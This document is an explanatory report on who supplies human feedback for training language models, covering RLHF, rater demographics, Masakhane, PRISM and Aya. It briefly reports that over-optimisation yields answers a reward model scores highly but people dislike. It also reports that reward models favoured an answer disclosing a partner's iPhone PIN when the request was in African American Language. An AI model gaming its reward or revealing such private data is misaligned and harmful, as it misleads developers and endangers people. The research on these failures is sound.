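# Multilingual and Global South efforts to broaden who supplies AI feedback

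## What human feedback is and who has supplied it

Human feedback is any human input used to teach an AI language model how to respond, whether a written example, an edit, a rating, or a choice between two answers. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. At this stage it can write fluently, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it again on a far smaller collection of human judgements about what a good answer looks like. Those judgements affect what the model helps with, what it refuses, and which varieties of a language it handles well.

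Critics object that these judgements come from a narrow group of people who work mostly in English and follow standards set by a few companies. Several projects have tried to include a wider range of people. Masakhane, a research community for African languages, is made up largely of people who speak them. In 2024, the research lab Cohere For AI released Aya, a dataset and model that drew on volunteers writing in many languages. PRISM and similar collections gathered preferences from people in different countries. How such projects can change a model depends on the kind of feedback they collect, because each kind enters training at a different point.

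### How feedback enters a model

Much of the later work follows a method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

Human feedback begins with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers written by people. The model learns to imitate the answers. Training a model on demonstrations so that it follows instructions is called instruction fine-tuning or, in many papers, supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Its contractors wrote most of them, and customers typed the rest into OpenAI's website.

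The next stage is preference comparison. In the simplest version, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. OpenAI asked its contractors to rank between four and nine answers at once, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI's comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.

A person cannot sit beside the model and judge every answer it produces in training, so developers train a stand-in. The reward model is a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. It learns from the comparisons by way of this formula:

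P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how much higher A's score is than B's. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A's is one point higher, and about 95% if it is three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which pushes the score of each chosen answer up and that of each rejected answer down.

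The formula has no term for who the rater was. If six in ten raters prefer A, the best fit scores A about 0.4 points higher than the alternative, and a model trained to maximise the score will learn to produce A. Disagreement is common, and how to pool raters who disagree is a separate research problem. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its instruction-tuned version, because too much optimisation for the score tends to produce answers that the reward model rates highly but people do not. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels. The reward model thus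 extends the judgements of a small group to a very large number of answers.

The method worked well enough to spread. OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. One newer variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers also increasingly use another AI model to write or judge the answers, as Chalkidis (2025) describes in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what five companies had published about six model families up to August 2025.

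### The people on record

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The only information on their origins comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe each accounted for 5%, or one person.

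Later papers appear to have misreported this small survey. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes OpenAI's annotators in general as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 50% of all its crowd workers. The likely source is the InstructGPT survey, where the two nationalities made up 44% of respondents, or about eight people, on one project in 2022. Chalkidis reports that 53% of the contractors were based in Southeast Asia, but that figure is for ethnicity, not residence. The survey offered no South Asian option, so some of the Bangladeshi contractors probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the closest option.

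Other early pools of raters had a different makeup. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising text, reports a survey of 21 raters, who were more likely to be White and American. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's 2022 raters, whose work preceded the first Claude model, all lived in the United States, and 68% were White.

OpenAssistant, an open project, tried to do without contractors. Volunteers wrote both sides of conversations with an imagined assistant, then rated and ranked the assistant's replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 13,500 volunteers and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. That is far more people than supplied feedback for InstructGPT, though the group is not obviously broader in other respects. The paper reports that 89.1% of annotators were male and that their median age was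 26. Those figures appear to come from a survey announced on the project's Discord chat server and answered by 270 people, so they describe the most active volunteers better than the whole group. Those volunteers still matter, because a few heavy contributors produced much of the data.

Companies have since disclosed less about the raters for their large commercial models. Chalkidis found that most of what they disclose dates from their first papers. After InstructGPT, OpenAI's reports give no further information on who the raters are. In 2023 Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 model, but not how many people made them or what their backgrounds were. Anthropic's reports for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention data work platforms that engage and manage the workers. In its Gemini report, Google mentions considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain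 data creation and evaluation initiatives", but doesn't make clear whether these include preference data. The documents for Google's open Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen contain nothing on hiring. Some research datasets provide more detail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) documents 3,603 annotators living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

### Three claims in one criticism

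Critics who say AI feedback is too narrow usually claim that the data is mostly English, that the raters are mostly Western, and that the instructions and standards come from Western companies. These claims need separate evidence, and some are better supported than others.

The feedback datasets that anyone can inspect are mostly in English. An automatic classifier put InstructGPT's data at about 96% English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or higher. Contractors sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Volunteers made OpenAssistant's data less dominated by English, but English and Spanish still account for most of its messages, and those two languages together with Russian, French and Italian make up over 83%. The large Spanish share is mainly due to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine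 learning. The current share of English in the feedback data for commercial models is unknown. Anthropic stated in 2023 that it had added "some non-English human feedback data" for Claude 2 but, according to Chalkidis, never gave an amount.

The claim that the raters are mostly Western is much weaker. It holds for Anthropic's 2022 pool but not for InstructGPT, the most cited case, where roughly seven in ten survey replies came from nationals of the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). For most commercial models since then, nobody outside the companies can check it. Ordinary ChatGPT users could also give feedback in 193 countries as of January 2024, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which treats this as a significant gain in diversity. That seems too generous, because the number of countries doesn't show which users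 actually give feedback or what OpenAI then trains on.

A rater's nationality is a poor guide to whose preferences end up in the data, because the developer's instructions and standards also shape the ratings. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They also chose contractors partly by how often the candidates agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text and on ranking answers. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, the instructions told contractors to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. A Bangladeshi contractor who passes this screening and follows these rules is not simply reporting Bangladeshi preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to their contractors' preferences and their own, and they did not claim to have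 captured human values at large.

Anthropic's early project mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but all of them lived in the United States. OpenAI had a more international workforce and gave it detailed rules to follow. In both cases, much of the judgement in the data was American.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that while annotators do the labelling, project managers or the client who ordered the data often choose which values to prioritise. Chalkidis traces the aims of all six model families to one formula, "helpful, honest and harmless", which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021. In half of the cases, the documents do not state who chose the objectives. Alibaba, a Chinese company, makes Qwen, so the claim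 about Western companies is literally false of it, but the Qwen 2 report repeats Anthropic's formula word for word. Of the three claims, this one looks the strongest when checked against the early projects, whose instructions are public, and recruiting new raters does the least to address it.

### What shows up in the models

Who supplies feedback would matter little if models turned out the same regardless. OpenAI ran a small test of this by splitting its contractors into five groups, training reward models on the choices of four, and using them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for contractors in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the group left out. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test provides little evidence about how well the models would predict other people's choices.

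In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied four chat models built on two openly available base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They compared versions from before and after each stage of training, where the developers had released them. The models are now old, but few studies separate the stages this way.

The dialect test used transcripts of a guessing game in which one player describes a secret word and the other has to name it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each model read a transcript that stopped just before the right guess and had to supply the word. The base models got about 5% to 8% right in every dialect. Instruction fine-tuning raised accuracy on all three, but unequally. One fine-tuned version of Mistral gained 29.3 percentage points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. Across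 the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. The small initial gap calls for some caution, since a model that fails nearly every item has little room to show one, but the unequal gains are still large. They came mainly from training on demonstrations. Preference tuning, the stage that most criticism of raters addresses, had comparatively little effect.

Ryan and colleagues tested nine languages, among them Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and found that training meant to produce English-speaking assistants often improved performance in other languages as well, which contradicts the simple version of the criticism. On multiple-choice reading comprehension, performance improved significantly in most languages and got significantly worse in none. Results were more mixed on a task that required finding the answer in a passage. Tülu and Starling improved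 in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of nine, and all four models got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to the languages in the demonstrations. Tülu's developers intended their dataset to be in English, but 13.1% of it was in other languages, including 11,441 samples from OpenAssistant. Zephyr's was 99.9% English. Bengali had 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's. The researchers were comparing finished models and could not vary one ingredient at a time, as they could have in a controlled experiment. If their explanation is right, it is encouraging for anyone who collects demonstrations in neglected languages, because a modest share seems to have a large effect.

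For opinions, they measured how closely each model's spread of answers to 245 international survey questions matched the answers of people in each of seven countries. Before alignment, Llama 2 matched Nigerian opinion 2.5 points better than American opinion, but the chat version matched American opinion 3.5 points better. Llama 2's closer match to American opinion also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points over Jordanian opinion and from 1.4 to 3.1 points over Chinese opinion, while the gaps between the United States and both Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other models moved in similar directions.

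The study cannot show that American raters caused this, because only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, and Meta has not disclosed whose. The other three models learned from comparisons made by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. A slanted reward model also does not always produce a language model with the same slant. When Ryan and colleagues had Starling's reward model score statements about countries, its ranking closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But the language model trained with that reward model kept roughly the preferences of its base model, probably because questions of this sort rarely came up in training.

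Reward models can also fail speakers inside a rich country. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them for bias against African American Language, a variety of English that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and rewrote the prompts and answers in African American Language using grammar and spelling rules that speakers had checked. All 17 models scored the better answer higher less often on the rewritten text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model favoured a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured the answer that gave the PIN away when the same request was in African American Language.

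The reward models also gave the rewritten answers lower scores overall, and they scored mainstream replies higher even when prompts were in African American Language. It is less certain how much of this is due to the dialect itself, because speakers had rated text from the spelling rules as only moderately natural, at about 3 out of 5, and some of the penalty may reflect odd machine-made sentences. Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of texts from tweets and transcribed speech, where people had written both versions. Nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream one higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts came without prompts, which makes them poorly suited to a reward model, so neither set of results settles whether the dialect itself lowers scores. The loss of accuracy is better supported, and Mire and colleagues suggest that it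 arises partly because African American Language is scarce in preference data.

Yang (2025) reports a related problem in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Reward models poorly matched several demographic groups' views on controversial topics, and prompting the models to take a particular group's side was not enough to correct this. Any count of raters by country would class speakers of African American Language as Western, so a project that recruits by nationality alone could add dozens of countries and still miss them.

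## Masakhane: research on African languages by their speakers

Masakhane's members include students, researchers and translators, who work together online to build datasets and language tools. The community recruits people by the languages they speak rather than by nationality. Members supply the data and often also decide what to build. Masakhane started with machine translation three years before ChatGPT, so its early datasets weren't made for chatbots.

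### From a conference to a community

The Masakhane community formed at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, one of a series of African gatherings on machine learning. *Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020) reported that Africa had 2,144 of the world's 7,111 living languages, but that only 5 of the 2,695 author affiliations at major language technology conferences in 2019 were African.

The founders set three goals. For Africa, they wanted to build a network of researchers whose work would help preserve its languages and make them more visible. For researchers in language technology, they planned to provide datasets, tools and new problems to study. They also hoped to learn how to run research across long distances, so that communities elsewhere could copy the method.

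Newcomers began with a ready-made notebook, a page of code they could run for free on Google's computers. They picked a language, trained a translation model and published the result. The training text came mostly from JW300, a collection of missionary translations that pairs English with 101 African languages. By February 2020, Masakhane had 144 participants from 17 African countries, the United States and Germany, and 25 contributors had published 30 results for 28 languages.

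### The people a translation system needs

Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, presented Masakhane's way of working as a method. In participatory research, people without formal research training take part in the research. They may only collect data, as crowdworkers do, or they may also choose the problem and interpret the results. Masakhane aimed for the second, fuller kind of participation.

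The method starts from the people a translation system needs. Content creators write or record something in one language, and translators put it into another. Curators choose texts for the dataset and check their quality. Language technologists train a model on the dataset, and evaluators judge its translations and tell the technologists what to improve. For English and French, all of these people exist and have what they need. Better systems lead to more translated text, which improves the systems further.

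For many African languages, the process breaks down at several points. Some writers have no keyboard with the letters they need, and there is little demand for what they write. Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had no Wikipedia articles in 2020. Curators from elsewhere often cannot read the language, so they miss good sources and don't notice when a translation doesn't match the original sentence. Few technologists come from the societies that speak these languages. Evaluators who know no speakers rely on automatic scores instead, which may be unsuitable.

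Masakhane tried to fill each role with a speaker of the language or, failing that, to put whoever filled it in touch with one. It had no entry requirements or fixed roles. Someone who joined hoping to translate teaching material could end up training a model. Members talked on the messaging service Slack and shared code, data and models on GitHub, a site for software projects. They met by video every week, voted on the agenda and published notes for anyone who missed the meeting. Experienced researchers from abroad mentored newcomers and learned about the languages in return. Of the 37 members who answered a survey in February 2020, 86.5% said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators.

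Some of these contacts led to data that outsiders would have struggled to find. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist obtain official translations that were public but hard to extract. A Namibian member gathered speakers of Damara to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. Cohere For AI later drew on Masakhane's method to organise Aya.

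### What the first volunteers produced

By the time the paper came out, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Of these, 33 had contributed 46 benchmarks, each consisting of a trained translation model, its test results and the code to reproduce them. The contributors chose the languages themselves, and the benchmarks covered translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and from three African languages into English.

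Eleven members then checked some of the models' translations, often with help from family or friends. Within ten days they corrected 707 translations in nine languages. The texts came from TED talks and a COVID-19 survey, and were very different from the religious material in JW300.

The researchers compared the machine translations with the corrected versions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The Igbo model had scored 34.9 on the JW300 test but scored only 11.9 on the COVID-19 survey. The Yoruba model, with a similar JW300 score and about as much training data, scored 85.9 on the survey. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to Igbo's dialects, which the model mixed, while the evaluator had to settle on one.

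They concluded that JW300 scores usually make a model look better than it is. Scores were lower on the corrected texts in six of the nine languages, even though a corrected text keeps some of the machine's wording and should therefore match its output more closely than an independent translation would. The ranking of languages is less reliable because most had a single evaluator, and a lenient one could account for part of Yoruba's high score.

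The volunteers' own translations went into the training data for some models. Their corrections were used only to evaluate the models, though Nekoto and colleagues suggested later using the corrections to adapt models to new subjects.

### Labels and ratings

Masakhane soon moved beyond translation. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset for named entity recognition, the task of finding people, places, organisations and dates in a text. Volunteers labelled local news in ten languages, with two to six people working on each. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) covered 20 languages, each labelled by three native speakers under a coordinator. The labels helped show that English is often a poor choice of training language when the target language has no labels of its own. Training on the best-suited other language instead of English raised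 accuracy by 14 points on average.

In both projects the labellers discussed their disagreements, which made the published agreement scores nearly perfect. For Nigerian Pidgin, discussion raised agreement from 0.65 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Discussion makes sense for place names, which usually have a right answer, but it would be a poor way to collect opinions about what a chatbot should say, because it removes the differences that a broader rater pool is supposed to capture.

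Ratings of translations come closer to the feedback that trains chatbots. For *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023), Wang, Adelani and colleagues worked with many Masakhane members to collect judgements for 13 language pairs, most of them involving an African language. At least two native speakers read each translation, marked its errors and scored it from 0 to 100. The project also produced AfriCOMET, a model that predicts such scores and so does much the same job as a reward model. The researchers trained it on ratings in better-resourced languages and used the African ratings to select and test it.

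A successor, *SSA-COMET*, did learn from African ratings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 ratings for 13 African languages and used most of them for training. The model predicted human scores about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger Google model. But only two people rated each language, or about 26 people in total. The correlation between the two raters' scores was 0.76 for Twi but 0.31 for Igbo and 0.25 for Zulu, so the researchers filtered the Igbo and Zulu ratings before training on them.

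### The shortage of preference comparisons

Masakhane's contributors have mainly supplied translations, labels, test sets and evaluations. A translation can serve as a demonstration, since it pairs an input with a good human output. Preference comparisons, the data behind most RLHF, are rare in African languages. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined open preference datasets and found that most were 96–99% English. The exception was about 12% non-English, mainly French and German.

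*Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages* (El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat, March 2026) is the closest match from Masakhane's circle to this report's subject. The study used 4,335 Wikipedia passages, each in a machine translation and a version revised by a human editor. Three native speakers per language, recruited through Masakhane, chose the better version without knowing which was which. They preferred the unedited machine translation in 86% of Zulu cases and 62% of Igbo cases, but only about 4% of Hausa cases. They often found that editors had made the text less fluent or left something out.

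The result is a reason not to assume that a human edit improves a text. It is weaker evidence about translation quality in general, because the researchers had selected pairs that differed only slightly. The texts were also encyclopedia articles, and comparing translations of them requires few of the judgements about tone, values or helpfulness needed to rate a chatbot's answers.

Some developers have made preference pairs for training chatbots in African languages. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes models for the languages of Uganda and includes examples from two such sets. One set pairs a correct fact with a false one, such as the right and wrong titles for the king of Buganda. The other pairs a normal answer with a glitch, such as a repeated phrase. These pairs teach a model to avoid clear mistakes, but they contain little about what Ugandans would like from an assistant.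 For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a language tutoring project, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferred answers and smaller models wrote the rejected ones, with no human choosing between them.

Even evaluations of finished models draw on very few people. For *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), two of the researchers compared their own model's answers to mathematics problems with those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They rated 54 samples and agreed on 41% of them. One of them called a tie about half the time, while the other never did. They preferred GPT-4o overall, but when they chose their own model, the most common reason was its better Swahili.

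### The African Languages Hub and its grants

Masakhane now also funds datasets, models and applications through the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which is anchored by its research foundation. In January 2026 the Hub called for proposals covering 50 languages, with support from Google.org, the Gates Foundation, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre. According to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI*, the Hub sought speech recordings in 18 languages, combined image, text and speech data in 40, and tests of how AI performs in everyday African settings. A pilot in 2025 drew 93 applications from 22 countries.

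A second programme, LINGUA Africa, offered grants of up to $250,000, with backing from the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. It received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, and the Hub announced 26 awardees at the 2026 Indaba in Lagos (Brittle Paper, 2026). All receive computing power, and some also receive cash. HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, will adapt speech tools to four Hausa dialects, and Makerere University in Uganda will record speech about maternal and child health in five languages. Most of the projects concern speech, text collections or practical tools, and none of their titles mentions comparing chatbot answers.

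The Masakhane African Languages Hub aims to "empower one billion Africans by 2029" with AI tools and resources. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* describes the selected projects as covering languages with more than 500 million speakers, a figure that counts potential rather than actual users. So far, LINGUA Africa has produced only a set of awards.

Research on African languages has grown since Masakhane began. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling* (2026) cites a review of over 800 publications from 2019 to 2024, most from 2023 and 2024. The 20 most-studied languages, out of more than 2,300, accounted for a major share of the research. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers tests of several models on 14 African languages, in which every model did better in English than in the African languages on average.

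### Who decides, who gets paid and who profits

Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021), in *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, call Masakhane's success "unparalleled" but would have liked researchers to consult language communities before setting the goals. They also note that taking part requires a constant internet connection, and recommend offline methods to reach more people. In Masakhane's defence, they say that its technologists are themselves users of what they build. Members also voted on agendas and picked their own languages. These points answer the criticism well for members, but most respondents to the 2020 survey were undergraduates, and a Luo-speaking farmer without internet access, for example, would have had no vote.

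The volunteers who labelled the first MasakhaNER dataset received no money, but all of them became authors of the paper. Authorship is probably worth more to a student who wants a research career than to a translator who does not. Labellers for the second version earned $10 an hour.

The dispute over ownership is harder to settle. *Power to the People?* (2022) presents Masakhane as an example of participation that gives people real influence, including a chance to object. It also warns that companies with more data and computing power could use the community's open datasets to improve their products, give little back, and become the accepted authorities on African languages. The paper contrasts this with a Māori project in New Zealand, whose community recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018. The community then refused to share the recordings with companies and insisted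 that any technology built on them primarily benefit Māori people.

African lawyers and researchers have since sought a compromise. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) sets out the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which gives users in Africa and other developing regions easier terms than users elsewhere. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, adopted the licence. Maseno University in Kenya also adopted it for datasets in Dholuo (also called Luo), according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) proposes a licence that allows research use and lets African businesses use the data commercially. Any proceeds must fund more data in the same language, which creates paid work for its speakers.

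Not every project has moved away from standard Creative Commons licences. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, was released under one that lets anyone use the data if they give credit, though its paper acknowledges that such licences have shortcomings for African communities. Creative Commons has discussed being clearer about where its licences do not work.

Without open licences, a language may stay out of the most widely used models because their developers cannot use its data. The argument for restrictions is that a community gives up its bargaining power once anyone can download its work. The better choice depends largely on whether speakers would benefit more from better commercial products or from a local industry that needs time to grow. Restrictions are also difficult to enforce because companies disclose so little about their training data that a breach could easily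 go unnoticed.

Foreign funding complicates the matter further. LINGUA Africa pays for open resources that could help to improve the AI products Google and Microsoft sell. The Masakhane African Languages Hub says it leads the programme, and its director, Chenai Chair, describes the grants as support for African-led work. But Microsoft thanks its partners for their help "throughout the evaluation and selection process", which suggests the funders had a say in who received money. Five of the 26 awardees are based in the United States, France or the United Arab Emirates. Local funding appears scarce. Even Okorie and Omino's work on NOODL had funding from the Mozilla Foundation and Meta, alongside support from the University of Pretoria.

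## Collecting preferences across countries and languages

Masakhane's members have mostly gathered text that people wrote, translated or labelled. Other researchers have tried to broaden who contributes to a later stage of training by asking people in many countries which of several chatbot answers they prefer.

### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One group roughly matched the age, gender and ethnic mix of Britain, and another that of the United States. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate country studies with quotas so that Prolific's many European workers would not dominate the sample. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone had to take part in English.

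Participants first answered questions about themselves and wrote instructions for an ideal AI assistant. Each then held about six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that divides their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the model whose answer they rated highest. Over a month at the end of 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated 68,371 answers. Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, Kirk and colleagues gave participants no rules for judging answers.

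Preferences varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, a small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the ranking also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people. Preferences also varied by topic. Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in open conversation, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

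People also asked the models about different subjects. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. But different questions don't explain all of the disagreement, since people who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

### The answers on offer

Raters can only choose from the answers they are shown, which limits the preferences that even a very diverse group can express. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one rater may prefer a reply that draws on religious faith and another a secular one. If every answer shown is secular, their choices cannot reveal that difference.

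In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers at Meta compared people's preferences with the answers models give. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For a range of everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers, most of them written to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or personal freedom against security. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and individualist values. The range of their answers covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

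Sampling several answers from a model, the usual way to make comparisons, did little to fix this. A set of four sampled answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers told the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

They also tried to train models towards particular values using PRISM's prompts. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers beat their starting versions about half the time, no better than chance. Those fine-tuned on the more varied answers won around 70–90% of comparisons. A model based on GPT-4o picked the preferred answers for training and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model could learn from the datasets, not what people in any country want.

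Meta used the varied answers to collect the Community Alignment dataset. Its annotators made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, compared with only about 1% of PRISM's. They explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how much people disagree about the same answers. But the dataset covers only English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and its only Global South countries are Brazil and India.

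*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset that covers more countries by using survey responses instead of asking people to compare answers. It draws on the responses of 100 people in each of 20 countries to a large international survey of values. Language models turned these into about 500,000 comparisons, all in English. For a respondent who said that family matters more than work, for example, a model might invent a dilemma about the two, then write one answer that fits this view and another that doesn't.

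Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of a Llama model for five countries and compared the values in their answers with an older survey of managers. Training reduced the mismatch with the survey by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). They then asked people which answers were more typical of their country's values. The country-specific PLURAL version had a 72% chance of beating the original model in India and a 71% chance in Japan. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which was not a statistically significant lead. These tests used the prompts on which the models differed most, so the difference would be harder to notice in ordinary use.

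The survey responses can also bring discriminatory views into the training data. If a respondent thought that men have more right to a job than women, for example, PLURAL contains training examples that defend that position. Agarwal and colleagues leave others to decide when a model should reflect such views.

### How Aya models learned preferences

The first Aya model, which drew on volunteers' writing in many languages, learned from demonstrations and had no preference training. Researchers at Cohere For AI later applied preference training to Aya 23, a model for 23 languages spoken by about half the world's population.

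In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. One Cohere model answered in English, and software translated its answers. Another, Command R+, answered directly in each language. Cohere's reward model chose the direct answer over the translated one 91% of the time, so the comparisons probably taught Aya more about avoiding the stilted style of machine translation than about its users' values.

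An AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared the models' answers in place of a person. The best newly trained version won 54.4% of comparisons with the original and lost 35.8%, with the rest tied. Preference data in five languages worked about as well as the same amount spread over all 23. It also helped in the other 18 languages, which is good news for languages without preference data, though Aya 23 had already learned those 18 in earlier training. People wrote the original prompts and corrected some of the test translations, but no speakers of the 23 languages chose between answers for the training data.

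Native speakers contributed more to a project on harmful content. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 prompts per language that might elicit harmful answers from a model. The writers marked whether recognising each harm took local knowledge. In one Filipino prompt, the writer asked why the Badjao, an indigenous group with little access to schooling, shouldn't be educated. Command R+ then produced variations on a sample of the prompts, two models answered them, and GPT-4 chose the better answers.

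After training in six languages, the model with the best balance of safety and general quality gave 54.7% fewer harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 also rated it better than the original on general tasks 71% of the time. Surprisingly, a model whose safety examples were all local gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the prompts about widely recognised harms, compared with 12.2% for a model trained on examples of those harms.

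Aakanksha and colleagues also had native speakers check a sample of the answers. The speakers labeled 56.7% of the original model's answers and 30.5% of the trained model's as harmful, while GPT-4 labeled 30.8% and 14.4% as harmful. The researchers took the overall agreement as support for using GPT-4, and it did rank the four models they tested in the same order as people did. But it found only about half as much harm. A developer who relied on it could reasonably conclude that the training had helped, but would badly underestimate how many harmful answers remained.

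Tiny Aya, a more recent family of small models with 3.35 billion parameters, supports more than 70 languages, according to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026). However, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that Tiny Aya strongly favours the languages with the most data and underperforms on those with less.

### Why a wider pool may not change the outcome

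Even when people make the comparisons, adding new groups may not change what the model learns. Suppose that 80% of group X and 10% of group Y prefer answer A to answer B. With 80 raters from X and 20 from Y, A gets 66% of the votes. With 60 from X and 40 from Y, A still wins with 52%. With 50 from each, A loses with 45%, and Y's preference overrides X's. A loses once X's share of the pool drops below about 57%.

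The extra raters have some effect before that point. Under the usual reward formula, moving the pool from 80–20 to 60–40 would shrink A's lead over B from about 0.66 points to 0.08, so training would push the model towards A less strongly. But as long as the model has to give everyone the same answer, no mix of raters will satisfy most people in both groups.

PRISM shows how widely people's preferences can differ. In its American sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others picked at random. Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that chose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the population as a whole better but left non-white participants worse off.

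In other cases, people would be happy with several answers, and a vote for the best one hides this. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers recruited 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on local topics. Three people judged each prompt, and each could accept as many of its three answers as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers each had the support of at least two people.

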